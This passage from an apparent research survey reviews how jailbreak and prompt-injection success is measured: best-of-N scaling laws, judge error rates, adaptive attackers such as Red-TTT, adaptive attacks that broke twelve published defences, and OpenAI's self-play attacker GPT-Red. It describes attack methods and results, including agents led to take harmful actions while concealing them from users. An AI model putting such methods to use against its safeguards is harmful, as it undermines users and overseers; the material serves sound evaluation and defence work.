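Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests, using all twelve combinations of three kinds of attack, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to forecast the success rate at 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and the errors in its results table, although its introduction gives 1.25. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true p, had an average error of 12.04 points. It therefore predicts that a request with no success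 in 100 attempts will never succeed, the same mistake that made some of Hughes and colleagues' forecasts inaccurate.

SABER made its largest error on GPT-4.1 mini, where it predicted that random changes to the text would succeed on 82.5% of requests and the measured rate was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, usually by less than three percentage points. In half of the combinations the measured rate was above 97%, so there was little room for a forecast to be too high. The test also covered only a tenfold increase in attempts, and several curves can look alike over that range.

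Which of two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini worked better depended on the number of attempts, and this result needs no extrapolation. Adding machine-generated text to the request succeeded more often on the first attempt than making random changes to the text. By 15 attempts the order had reversed, and at 1,000 attempts random changes succeeded on 93% of requests and the other attack on 75%. A tester who compared them with one attempt per request would have misjudged which attack works better for someone who keeps trying.

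### From polynomial to exponential growth

A power law is a kind of polynomial decline, and so far the only exception was Llama 3 8B. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that a strong attack can produce such exceptions on purpose. They compared plain harmful requests with the same requests plus text designed to weaken the model's refusals. (They call the added text a prompt injection, but it comes from the person making the request, so the attack is a jailbreak.) For plain requests the unbroken share followed a power law. With the added text it could follow

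1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

where C, ν and μ are constants. The last factor stays close to 1 until N approaches 1/μ, and then it takes over. With μ = 0.001, it lowers the unbroken share by about 10% at 100 attempts, which a tester could easily miss. At 10,000 attempts it lowers the share by more than 99.99%.

Halder and colleagues derive both patterns from one assumption about the safest requests. Let s = 1 − p be the chance that a single response is safe. They assume that s has an upper limit across requests, equal to e^(−μ), and that the share of requests within a small relative distance ε of this limit is proportional to ε^ν. If the limit is 1, then μ is zero, some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, and the formula reduces to a power law. If the limit is below 1, even the safest request has some minimum chance of failure, so the chance that every response to it is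 safe falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

In these terms, a strong attack raises the average success rate and also eliminates the nearly safe requests that would otherwise keep the curve from reaching 100%. Whether it does so seems to depend on the model. With adversarial text added, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B bent sharply away from a power law, while the curve for a stronger model, which the researchers call GPT-Turbo 4.5, stayed close to one. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) reports consistent trends across two attack methods, two sets of harmful requests and models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

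Halder and colleagues also offer an explanation from the physics of disordered magnets. In their simplified model, each possible response is a string of binary values. Responses form clusters, and some of the most probable clusters count as unsafe. Adversarial text acts like a magnetic field that moves probability towards the unsafe clusters. A weak field leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, which gives a power law, while a strong field gives every request a minimum chance of failure, which gives exponential growth. This proves that such a mechanism could produce both curves, but it is only weak evidence that language models work this way.

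### An exponent that drifts

Biroli disputes both the power law and the exponential ending. His model assigns each request a barrier of height −ln p, which is 4.6 when p = 0.01 and 9.2 when p = 0.0001. These heights roughly follow a normal distribution across requests, so extremely high barriers are rarer than a power law requires.

After N attempts, the unbroken requests are mostly those with barriers above ln N. As N grows, that threshold moves further into the tail of the bell curve, where the number of requests drops increasingly steeply. The local exponent, which is the slope of the curve against N over a short range on logarithmic axes, therefore keeps rising. Under a true power law, it would settle at a fixed value.

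In Biroli's model, each barrier has one part that is fixed for a given request and another that varies randomly between altered versions of that request. Only the second part depends on the temperature setting. Five numbers describe the system: the average and spread of each part across requests, and the correlation between the parts. Because the model includes temperature explicitly, Biroli could fit it at temperature 1 and test its predictions of success rates at four other temperatures. Its errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a version in which temperature affected the whole barrier.

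Biroli fitted the model to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and three members of the Qwen 2.5 family, including a 7-billion-parameter base model that had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. The base model had almost no barrier. He adjusted the strength of the random noise separately for each model to make success rates comparable, and changing the strength changed the numbers. The numbers therefore measure how well a model resists one attack at one strength, as scored by one judge.

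The clearest evidence of drift comes from the instruction-trained Qwen 2.5 7B, whose local exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.49 at 100, 0.63 at 300, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. Biroli limited this comparison to the range in which no single request made up more than half of the unbroken share, so one unusual request did not cause the increase. With a stricter judge, the exponents were lower but rose in the same way.

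He then compared forecasts on two Qwen models, using 400 requests from AdvBench. Each method used data from 100 altered versions of every request to predict the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 versions, and a separate run supplied the true values. His model was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models. The beta distribution that Feng and colleagues use was off by a factor of about 1.7 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger. A simple power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the judge.

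This was an impressive extrapolation in the number of versions, but not in the number of responses. Biroli drew 300 responses to each of the 100 versions, so his fit used 30,000 responses per request, three times as many as the attack it predicted. A tester with only 100 responses per request would know much less about the small values of p. The comparison also favours his model because he designed it for this kind of random noise. SABER was tested on several kinds of attack, including one that rewrites the whole request.

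### Does the exponential ending belong to the model or the test?

The decline in the three-request example became exponential once a single request remained, and Biroli argues that the same thing happens in real tests. Any finite list has a hardest request, the one with the smallest p. Beyond about 1/p attempts, that request makes up most of the unbroken share, and the average declines exponentially. He takes the change to mean that the list has run out of hard requests.

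For Qwen 2.5 3B and Biroli's main judge, the change came at roughly 100 attempts, even with 400 requests. For a stricter judge, he estimates from his model that it would come at about 20,000 attempts, which is beyond the range of his data. He also repeated the calculation on random subsets of the requests. Each subset followed the general curve until its hardest request began to dominate the result, which happened later in larger subsets.

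That subset test can distinguish between the two explanations. As a tester adds requests, the exponential decline should begin at about the same number of attempts if a strong attack gives every possible request a minimum chance of failure, but later and later if the decline comes from the finite list. Biroli applied the test to his own data, in which the attack was random noise, but not to the stronger attacks that Halder and colleagues used. His result therefore shows that a finite list is enough to produce an exponential ending, but not whether it produced theirs.

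Comparing results with and without adversarial text does not show which account is correct either. A strong attack raises p for every request, including the hardest one on the list, so the exponential decline would start earlier under attack on both accounts.

For a developer, the disagreement concerns requests that are not on the list. If Halder and colleagues are right about an attack, repeated attempts will defeat the language model on any request of that kind, and fairly soon. If Biroli is right, a longer list would have included harder requests, which the language model would have resisted for longer. Biroli's mathematics also implies that, given the same average barrier, a language model whose barriers vary widely fails sooner on its easiest requests but still resists more requests after very many attempts. Which is preferable depends on whether the easy requests are also the dangerous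 ones, which the mathematics cannot represent.

### Requests that never succeed

The power laws above and Biroli's model assume that p is greater than zero for every request. If a share z of requests has p = 0, no number of attempts will break them, and ASR@N levels off at 1 − z. The formula of Halder and colleagues can describe this case, because setting both μ and ν to zero leaves a constant unbroken share. The beta distribution puts no probability at exactly zero, so it cannot describe this case.

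Whether p can be zero depends on the whole system. A model that samples from all possible tokens at an ordinary temperature gives every finite text some probability, so p is never exactly zero for the model alone. But many services remove the least likely tokens before sampling, and a filter may block every version of a request that an attack can generate. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the attack sent the LlamaGuard 3 filter the same input 100 times for each of 100 requests. The filter let through all 100 copies for 10 requests, none for 86, and some for the other four.

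A forecast can be badly wrong if some requests have p = 0. The table continues the earlier example, in which attacks have succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts. In the last row, half of the remaining requests (20% of the total) have p = 0, and the other half follow the formula with α = 0.4.

| Assumption | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
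| α = 0.4, no zeros | 84% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| α = 0.1, no zeros | 68% | 75% | 84% | 100% |
| α = 0.4, a fifth at zero | 72% | 77% | 79% | 80% |

At 10,000 attempts, the last two rows differ by two percentage points, or about three requests in a test of 159. No tester could reliably tell the two cases apart, even though every request eventually succeeds in one and a fifth of requests never succeed in the other.

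More attempts can detect smaller success rates, but no number of failures can show that a request's per-attempt success probability, p, is zero. If a request has no success in 10,000 attempts, the rule of three gives an upper bound on p of about 0.03% at 95% confidence. A request with p = 0.00001 would pass such a test about 90% of the time, while one with p = 0 would always pass. Telling the two apart requires a further assumption about the shape of the distribution of p across requests, which the forecast was supposed to learn from the data.

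Adding a lump at zero to the model doesn't always solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues tried this to extend their results beyond 100 attempts, and used a beta distribution for the other requests. For one defended model, the fitted curve gave a success rate of 55.3% at 100 attempts, but they had measured 67.0%. One group of requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and a long tail rarely did, and a single beta distribution could not fit both. They declined to draw any conclusion about larger numbers of attempts. Comparing the fitted curve with the measurements is a useful check on any such forecast, because a curve that misses the data used to fit it is a poor guide to results beyond that data.

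In Biroli's data, 43 of the 400 requests to Qwen 2.5 7B had no success in 10,000 attempts when he counted a success only if two automated judges agreed. The success rate can never exceed 89% if all 43 have p = 0, but it will eventually reach 100% if they are merely very hard. His model assumes their barriers are too high for the test to measure, which is reasonable but rules out p = 0 from the start.

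Errors by the judge can also hide requests with a zero success rate, because a judge that sometimes marks harmless responses as harmful will eventually report a success on any request. On the 20 hardest requests for Qwen 2.5 3B, Biroli checked by hand 97 responses that his main judge had marked as harmful and a stricter judge had not, and found that only two were harmful. The main judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of responses to these requests, so a request that the model always refused would still appear to succeed after about 70 attempts. The exponential decline that began near 100 attempts under this judge therefore mostly reflected the judge's mistakes.

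## Studies of how success is judged and counted

A judge's false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts in the same way as a model's failures. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the chance that the judge marks a harmless response as harmful. If the model never fails and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^N. With f = 0.5%, a tester who relied on this judge for 500 attempts per request would report an ASR@500 of about 92% for a perfectly safe model. In a similar example from Nguyen and colleagues, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly mark 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 attempts.

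Missed successes distort the results less than false alarms do. A judge that misses half of the successes halves the apparent p, so the curve reaches the same height after about twice as many attempts. False alarms give every request a minimum apparent p, as happened with Biroli's main judge. Suppose a request really succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge catches every success but has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. It will flag about 0.6% of the responses, and only one flag in six will be correct. Flags are therefore least reliable on the hardest requests, which determine the success rate at large N.

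Validating a judge for very long runs is impractical. To keep false successes below 5% of requests at 10,000 attempts, the judge's false-positive rate, f, would have to be about 5 in a million. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 585,000 harmless responses without one false alarm. Having people read every flagged response, as Hughes and colleagues did, is much easier, but it doesn't recover the harmful responses that the judge missed.

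### How often judges are wrong

The 0.5% false-alarm rate in the example is slightly lower than the rate for the most cautious judge in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026). The study ran eight judges on identical responses from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 of these responses by hand and counted 48 as successes. The most cautious judge, a classifier from the HarmBench project, wrongly flagged six of the other 992 responses (0.6%) and missed 21 of the 48 successes. The judge that agreed best with the human labels, a language model with written criteria, made eight false alarms and missed nine successes.

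At an error rate of 0.6%, the formula gives a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in 500 attempts. The true figure could be lower because errors tend to cluster. For example, OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged 34 of the Llama 3 responses, and 32 of those 34 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. A judge like this may flag nearly every refusal on one topic and none on another. Applying the formula to its average error rate then overstates the chance of a false alarm, just as using an average p overstates the chance of success.

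Judges do worse on responses that are hard to classify. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six common judges on 730 human-labelled responses from two sets. The best judge wrongly flagged 5.8% of the unsuccessful responses in one set and 3.9% in the other. The second set contains no refusals, so these rates should not be applied to a long run in which the model mostly refuses. Both sets are in English, and each comes from researchers who also designed one of the judges.

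A judge's error rates can differ between the responses used to check it and the benchmark it scores. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, compared with human labels, its judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, but on the benchmark it flagged 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks. Its false-alarm rate must therefore have been much lower on the benchmark than in the check, so researchers cannot use the published error rates to correct the results.

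*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how judge errors affect best-of-N attacks. The researchers attacked four open-weight models, ran an automated judge on the responses, and had people label 6,642 of those it flagged. They then corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed. In one comparison, this moved best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction is reasonable when an attack stops at the first flag, but it lowers the rate too much when a request has several flagged responses, because only one of them has to be real for the attack to succeed.

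Four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time on a balanced selection of these responses. A first judge had already flagged every response, so these were difficult cases, and the judges' accuracy on them is weak evidence of how they would judge plain refusals. The preprint also contradicts itself on how many flags were correct. Its counts imply that 22% of the labelled responses were harmful, but its percentages give 78%. Still, the judges often made the same mistakes, and on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. This is important for anyone relying on a panel of judges.

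Judge errors can also distort comparisons between models. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate for a single attempt per request is

measured rate = (share of real successes caught) × α + f × (1 − α).

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that each have a true failure rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. On one model, the judge detects 90% of failures and has a 30% false-alarm rate, so the measured failure rate is 60%. On the other, it detects 76% of failures and has a 16% false-alarm rate, so the measured failure rate is 46%. The measured rates differ only because the judge makes different mistakes on the two models.

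Wan and colleagues found a case in which the choice of judge changed which model appeared safer. By human labels, one attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3, which is no meaningful difference. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% with the HarmBench classifier, which would make Llama 3 look safer, but 3.5% and 7.7% with OpenAI's service, which would make Llama 2 look safer.

### Not refusing and actually helping

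Some disagreements between judges reflect different definitions of success rather than errors. Keyword matching counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with two other judges in a test of eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 requests. One was a classifier trained on human preferences. The other, stricter judge was a language model following the published StrongREJECT criteria, which give refusals a score of zero and rate other responses from 1 to 5 for how specific and convincing they are. A response counted as a success if its two ratings totaled more than 6.

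An attack that translated requests into less widely spoken languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases under keyword matching, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the stricter judge. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. Much of the gap comes from responses that only translated the request back into English, as 31 of the 50 final responses did on one model.

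Differences in strictness alone do not explain all the results. The classifier found no successes for an attack that used fictional scenarios, while the supposedly stricter judge found that it succeeded in 37.3% of cases. The experiment cannot show which judge was right because it has no human labels for individual responses.

Many researchers don't say which kind of success they mean. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from major conferences and found that 66 reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left the judge to decide what counted as harmful.

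Wan and colleagues distinguish compliance (the model did what the request asked) from harmful consequence (the output could cause harm). When labelling responses, they weigh the two differently depending on the subject. A response about weapons or hacking counts if it gives steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not work. A fake news response counts only if it could plausibly cause harm, so an obvious joke does not count.

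The MLCommons benchmark scores each response on whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it materially increases the user's ability to carry it out. For most kinds of harm, the top score on either one makes the response a violation, so a response can violate the standard without containing any usable information. When nine people labelled the same 40 responses to test the scheme, they agreed less on whether a response would help the user (reliability score 0.63) than on whether it was a violation (0.88).

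### Are the answers correct?

A model's instructions can be specific and convincing but still wrong. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) reports that common judging methods based on GPT-4 overestimated success by an average of 27% compared with manual analysis, and argues for judging answers on their accuracy and substance.

Checking the accuracy of dangerous instructions takes expertise and may itself be dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. They then jailbroke the models and measured how much accuracy fell on the questions the models answered. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, while the worst reduced it by 92% in mathematics.

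That result suggested that many successful jailbreaks produce poor answers, but the loss of quality has shrunk as models have improved. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, when allowed to reason at the greatest length, lost 7.7%. Weaker models often failed to decode requests that a jailbreak had disguised, but stronger ones could decode them and still answer. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to assume that a jailbreak will make a model's answers much worse.

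For each jailbreak, the researchers kept the best score from ten ways of posing the questions, which is what a skilled attacker might achieve. Performance may drop more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test that required the model to carry out a task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average.

These results are compatible with the high false-alarm rates in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Many flagged responses may not help at all, while a strong model that actually complies gives answers nearly as good as its usual ones. Neither kind of study measures whether the answer would help someone more than a textbook or a web search.

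### How attempts are counted

Even with a perfect judge, two success rates may measure different things. Huang and colleagues' 2023 study reported an 89% success rate on Llama 2 13B for changing the generation settings, compared with 31% for a rival attack. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first rate was based on 392 responses per request and the second on one. If each attempt at a request has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%.

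They repeated the experiment with 49 responses per request at each setting. The share of responses that succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature. Raising the temperature lowered the chance that a response would succeed for many requests, while raising it from almost zero to a small chance for others. These effects roughly cancel in an average over single attempts, but a small chance per attempt becomes a larger chance of at least one success over repeated attempts.

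Plain repetition is a hard baseline for jailbreaks to beat. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 unaltered requests 50 times at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on the same model and requests, the best had reached 88% with a similar judge. Some of the requests were barely harmful, so a success was not necessarily dangerous help. The researchers thought that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

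Nguyen and colleagues tested the same model with more clearly harmful requests, sending each one 100 times unchanged. The success rate was 100% when judged by keywords, 80% by the classifier, 50% by the stricter judge and about 42% by a manual reviewer. The reviewer had no formal criteria but agreed with most of the successes counted by the stricter judge, so repetition seems to have produced some real failures. The study was small, ran the test only once and used a model from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

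How attempts are arranged can also change which attack looks best. On another model, Vicuna 7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, compared with 32% for the fictional-scenario attack. The rewriting attack had up to 25 responses per request, spread over five searches, while the fictional-scenario attack had one response. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack five responses and limited rewriting to a single search, rewriting fell to 16% and the fictional-scenario attack rose to 66%. They changed both the number of responses and the number of searches, so the experiment cannot show how much each mattered. In Feng and colleagues' test of SABER, increasing the number of attempts was enough to produce a similar reversal.

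### What a comparable result must state

Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates, partly because researchers have no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. The recommendations from Nguyen, Chouldechova, Wan and their colleagues overlap considerably and together call for the following details.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Definition of success | What a response must contain, the cut-off score, and whether anyone checked that the answer was correct |
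| Attempts | The maximum per request, the number of separate searches, when an attack stops, and any use of earlier results or helper models |
| Judge | Its version and instructions, with false alarms and misses measured separately for each model and attack |
| Model settings | The model version, temperature, other generation settings and general instructions |
| Success rates | Results at several values of N, beside the same number of attempts with the unaltered request |

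The cut-off score can matter as much as the choice of judge. Using one judge's ratings from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues found a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more, and 1.3% when they counted only the top score. The number of attempts is informative only if the attempts differ, as Zhang and colleagues found when they collected 100 copies of the same response.

To measure a judge's false alarms and misses, people must label some of the responses it flagged and some it did not. The judge that produces the final result should be separate from any judge that guides the attack, because a search can find responses that score highly without giving useful help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first, so that a single false alarm is less likely to decide the result.

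Nguyen and colleagues also recommend saving every input and response in order. Other researchers could then apply a different judge or calculate the success rate at a different N without repeating the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the saved data from earlier studies were not detailed enough for this.

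## Experiments with attackers that learn from each attempt

Unlike a best-of-N attacker, an adaptive attacker uses the response to each input to revise the next one. The attacker can be a person, a search program or another language model. Some attackers see only the response, while others also see a judge's score, which can show that one failed attempt came closer to success than another.

### Why a best-of-N curve is a lower bound

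Let p₁ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second succeeds if the first failed, and so on. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N).

If all these chances are equal, the formula is the same as for independent attempts. Suppose instead that an attacker starts with a 1% chance per attempt and learns enough to double it after every 20 attempts. After 60 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 76%, compared with 45% if the chance per attempt had stayed at 1%.

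An attacker who receives feedback can ignore it and make independent attempts, so the attacker's best strategy must do at least as well as best-of-N with the same source of inputs and the same number of attempts. A best-of-N curve is therefore a lower bound on what that many attempts can find. A particular feedback method can still do worse, for example by using up its attempts on small revisions of an idea that would never work.

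### Independent and sequential attempts at equal budgets

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared independent and sequential attacks at OpenAI in *GPT-Red*. A language model attacked a GPT-5-series model by writing messages meant to make it break its developer's instructions. The attacker either sent N independent messages or sent N messages in sequence, seeing the result of each before writing the next. More attempts helped in both conditions, but sequential attempts succeeded on more tasks for the same number of queries, and their lead grew with the number of queries. The attacker's parameters stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the record of earlier attempts in its input.

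That kind of learning did not help a weaker attacker. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model with 7 billion parameters to attack four other models on 200 HarmBench requests. It tested two established feedback methods, PAIR, which repeatedly revises a request, and TAP, which explores several lines of revision at once. It also tested a new method, also called Red-TTT, which changes the attacker itself. After each round of attempts, this method slightly adjusts the attacker's parameters to make inputs like the highest-scoring ones more likely. It discards these changes before the next request. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded, averaged over three versions of the attacker. Every method except the single attempt could make up to 120 attempts per request.

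| Target model | Single attempt | PAIR | TAP | Best-of-N | Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 8.5% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3% | 9.7% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8% | 14.0% | 24.5% | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.3% | 18.3% | 20.7% | 47.2% | 63.7% |

Red-TTT beat best-of-N in all twelve combinations of attacker and target, by 9 to 23 percentage points, and averaged 72.4% overall against 55.9% for best-of-N. It also succeeded on 23% to 69% of the requests that best-of-N had failed on in 120 attempts. Hu and colleagues extended the best-of-N run for one combination, where best-of-N needed about 17 times as many attempts to match Red-TTT. They do not expect that multiple to hold for other models.

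PAIR and TAP did far worse than best-of-N even though both use feedback. A stronger model can work out from a list of failures what to try next, but a small model may be poor at this. The OpenAI experiment and this one also used different tasks and search procedures, so comparing them cannot show whether the attacker's ability explains why their results differ.

Red-TTT's advantage was also fragile. On one combination, changing any single part of the method lowered its success rate from 66% to between 46% and 56%, compared with 49% for best-of-N. The same classifier guided the search and scored the final results, but Red-TTT kept its lead when Hu and colleagues used a separate judge to rescore the responses from one version of the attacker. The equal budgets count only attempts, not the computation used to update the attacker.

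### Defences that had passed their tests

Developers of defences often test them on a fixed list of known attacks, or with a general-purpose search that ignores how the defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of automated search they thought most likely to work, adapted it to the defence and gave it plenty of computation. They checked the successful attacks by hand.

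| Approach | Defences | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or repeating instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% success against each |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% against the first three, 71% against PIGuard |
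| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 95% against MELON |

Static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The result for circuit breakers shows how far a best-of-N figure can fall short. Against this defence, random alterations succeeded on only 52% of requests in the experiment by Hughes and colleagues, while the adaptive attack succeeded on every request. (The two experiments did not have matched budgets, so the gap is not a precise measure of what feedback adds.)

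An attacker can also learn from a published description of a defence. The defence MELON runs an agent (a model that uses tools such as email or a web browser) a second time with a different task, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. Nasr and colleagues' search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without information about this check, and 95% of the time with full information about it.

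They also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences. On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. The failure of an automated search is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. The result does not show that a typical person is a better attacker than the program, because the crowd had many more chances to find a good idea.

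The study tested whether each defence could fail and did not measure the effort required. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the defences would work against an attacker with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are inexpensive to run and stop unsophisticated attacks. The defences were tested on different tasks, so the table should not be used to rank them.

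### GPT-Red, an attacker trained by self-play

In most of these searches, the attacker starts afresh on each target. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, which it announced in July 2026, to be good at searching in general. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much computation as the company spends on the reinforcement learning stage of its recent products. (Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters so that actions that earn a reward become more likely.)

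The training method is self-play, in which attacker and defenders learn at the same time. In each exercise, a defender works on an ordinary task, and the attacker may change one thing the defender will read, such as an email or a web page. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, sees what happens, and submits a final version. It earns a reward if that version obeys the rules of the exercise and causes the specified failure. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its task. As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find others. Later versions of the attacker were generally better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so the attacker was not forgetting old methods as it learned new ones.

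### Comparison with human attackers

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated a public competition held in 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material read by agents. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of it. Across the 13 models, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 still failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

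OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that in the recreated scenarios GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for the human participants. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, the model they had trained to make GPT-Red. With a single attack and no feedback, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still, so both feedback and training helped.

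GPT-Red had some advantages in the comparison. It had trained against closely related models, whereas the human participants had split their efforts among 13 models whose names they did not know. It was also given the scenarios and goals. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

The original competition also provides evidence about how people learn. For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This doesn't establish that the attempts were independent, even though independent attempts would produce the same pattern, because the total combines hundreds of people with different skills and counts repeated successes in the same scenario. Successes sometimes accumulated faster when a participant found an attack that worked widely. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks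 succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A success can therefore make later attempts easier against other targets as well as the original one. Attacks transferred best from strong models to weak ones. Those that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the tested attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5.

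An attacker can also learn by practicing on a copy of the target. OpenAI tested GPT-Red against a vending machine managed by an AI agent in its office. GPT-Red tried many messages on a simulation before attacking the real system, where it achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. A service's limits on repeated attempts, and its monitoring for them, don't cover attempts made against a copy.

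### GPT-5.6 after training against GPT-Red

OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train several previous models. The table gives the failure rates that OpenAI and Wallace et al. report for GPT-5.6. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker's own message tries to override the developer's instructions.

| Test | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition, sent again | 0% |
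| Direct prompt injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| Indirect prompt injections by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Below 4% |
| Strong attacks and types of task kept out of training | From 11% to just under 50% |

GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of direct attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals. But the last row of the table shows that the model still failed often on the hardest attacks that it had not trained on. Some of those failures may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say prevent any model from reaching a perfect score on some of the tests.

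The first row shows the weakness of a static test. GPT-5.6 resisted every recorded human attack, yet GPT-Red still found new ones that worked in the same scenarios. Another of OpenAI's static tests no longer distinguishes between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the model's safety report, reports perfect scores against known prompt injections for both GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 Instant.

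The figure of just under 4% is an average over attempts, while the 84% for GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, so comparing them does not measure how much the model improved. An average over attempts also does not measure how many scenarios GPT-Red would eventually break if it kept trying. However, these tests left out the filters and other protections that surround the model in OpenAI's products, so the failure rate in use should be lower.

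The gains also seem to be mostly in prompt injection. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as recent predecessors when OpenAI tested it with jailbreaks that adapt during a conversation. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks, long conversations and images than on other attacks. OpenAI reports that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more resistant to jailbreaks, which it checked with a newer set of automated attackers.

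### How success depends on the attacker's ability

GPT-Red suggests that better models make better attackers. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They removed the refusal training from 22 open-weight models so that the models would act as attackers. Each attacker used four feedback methods, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. For each pair, the researchers kept the result of the most successful method.

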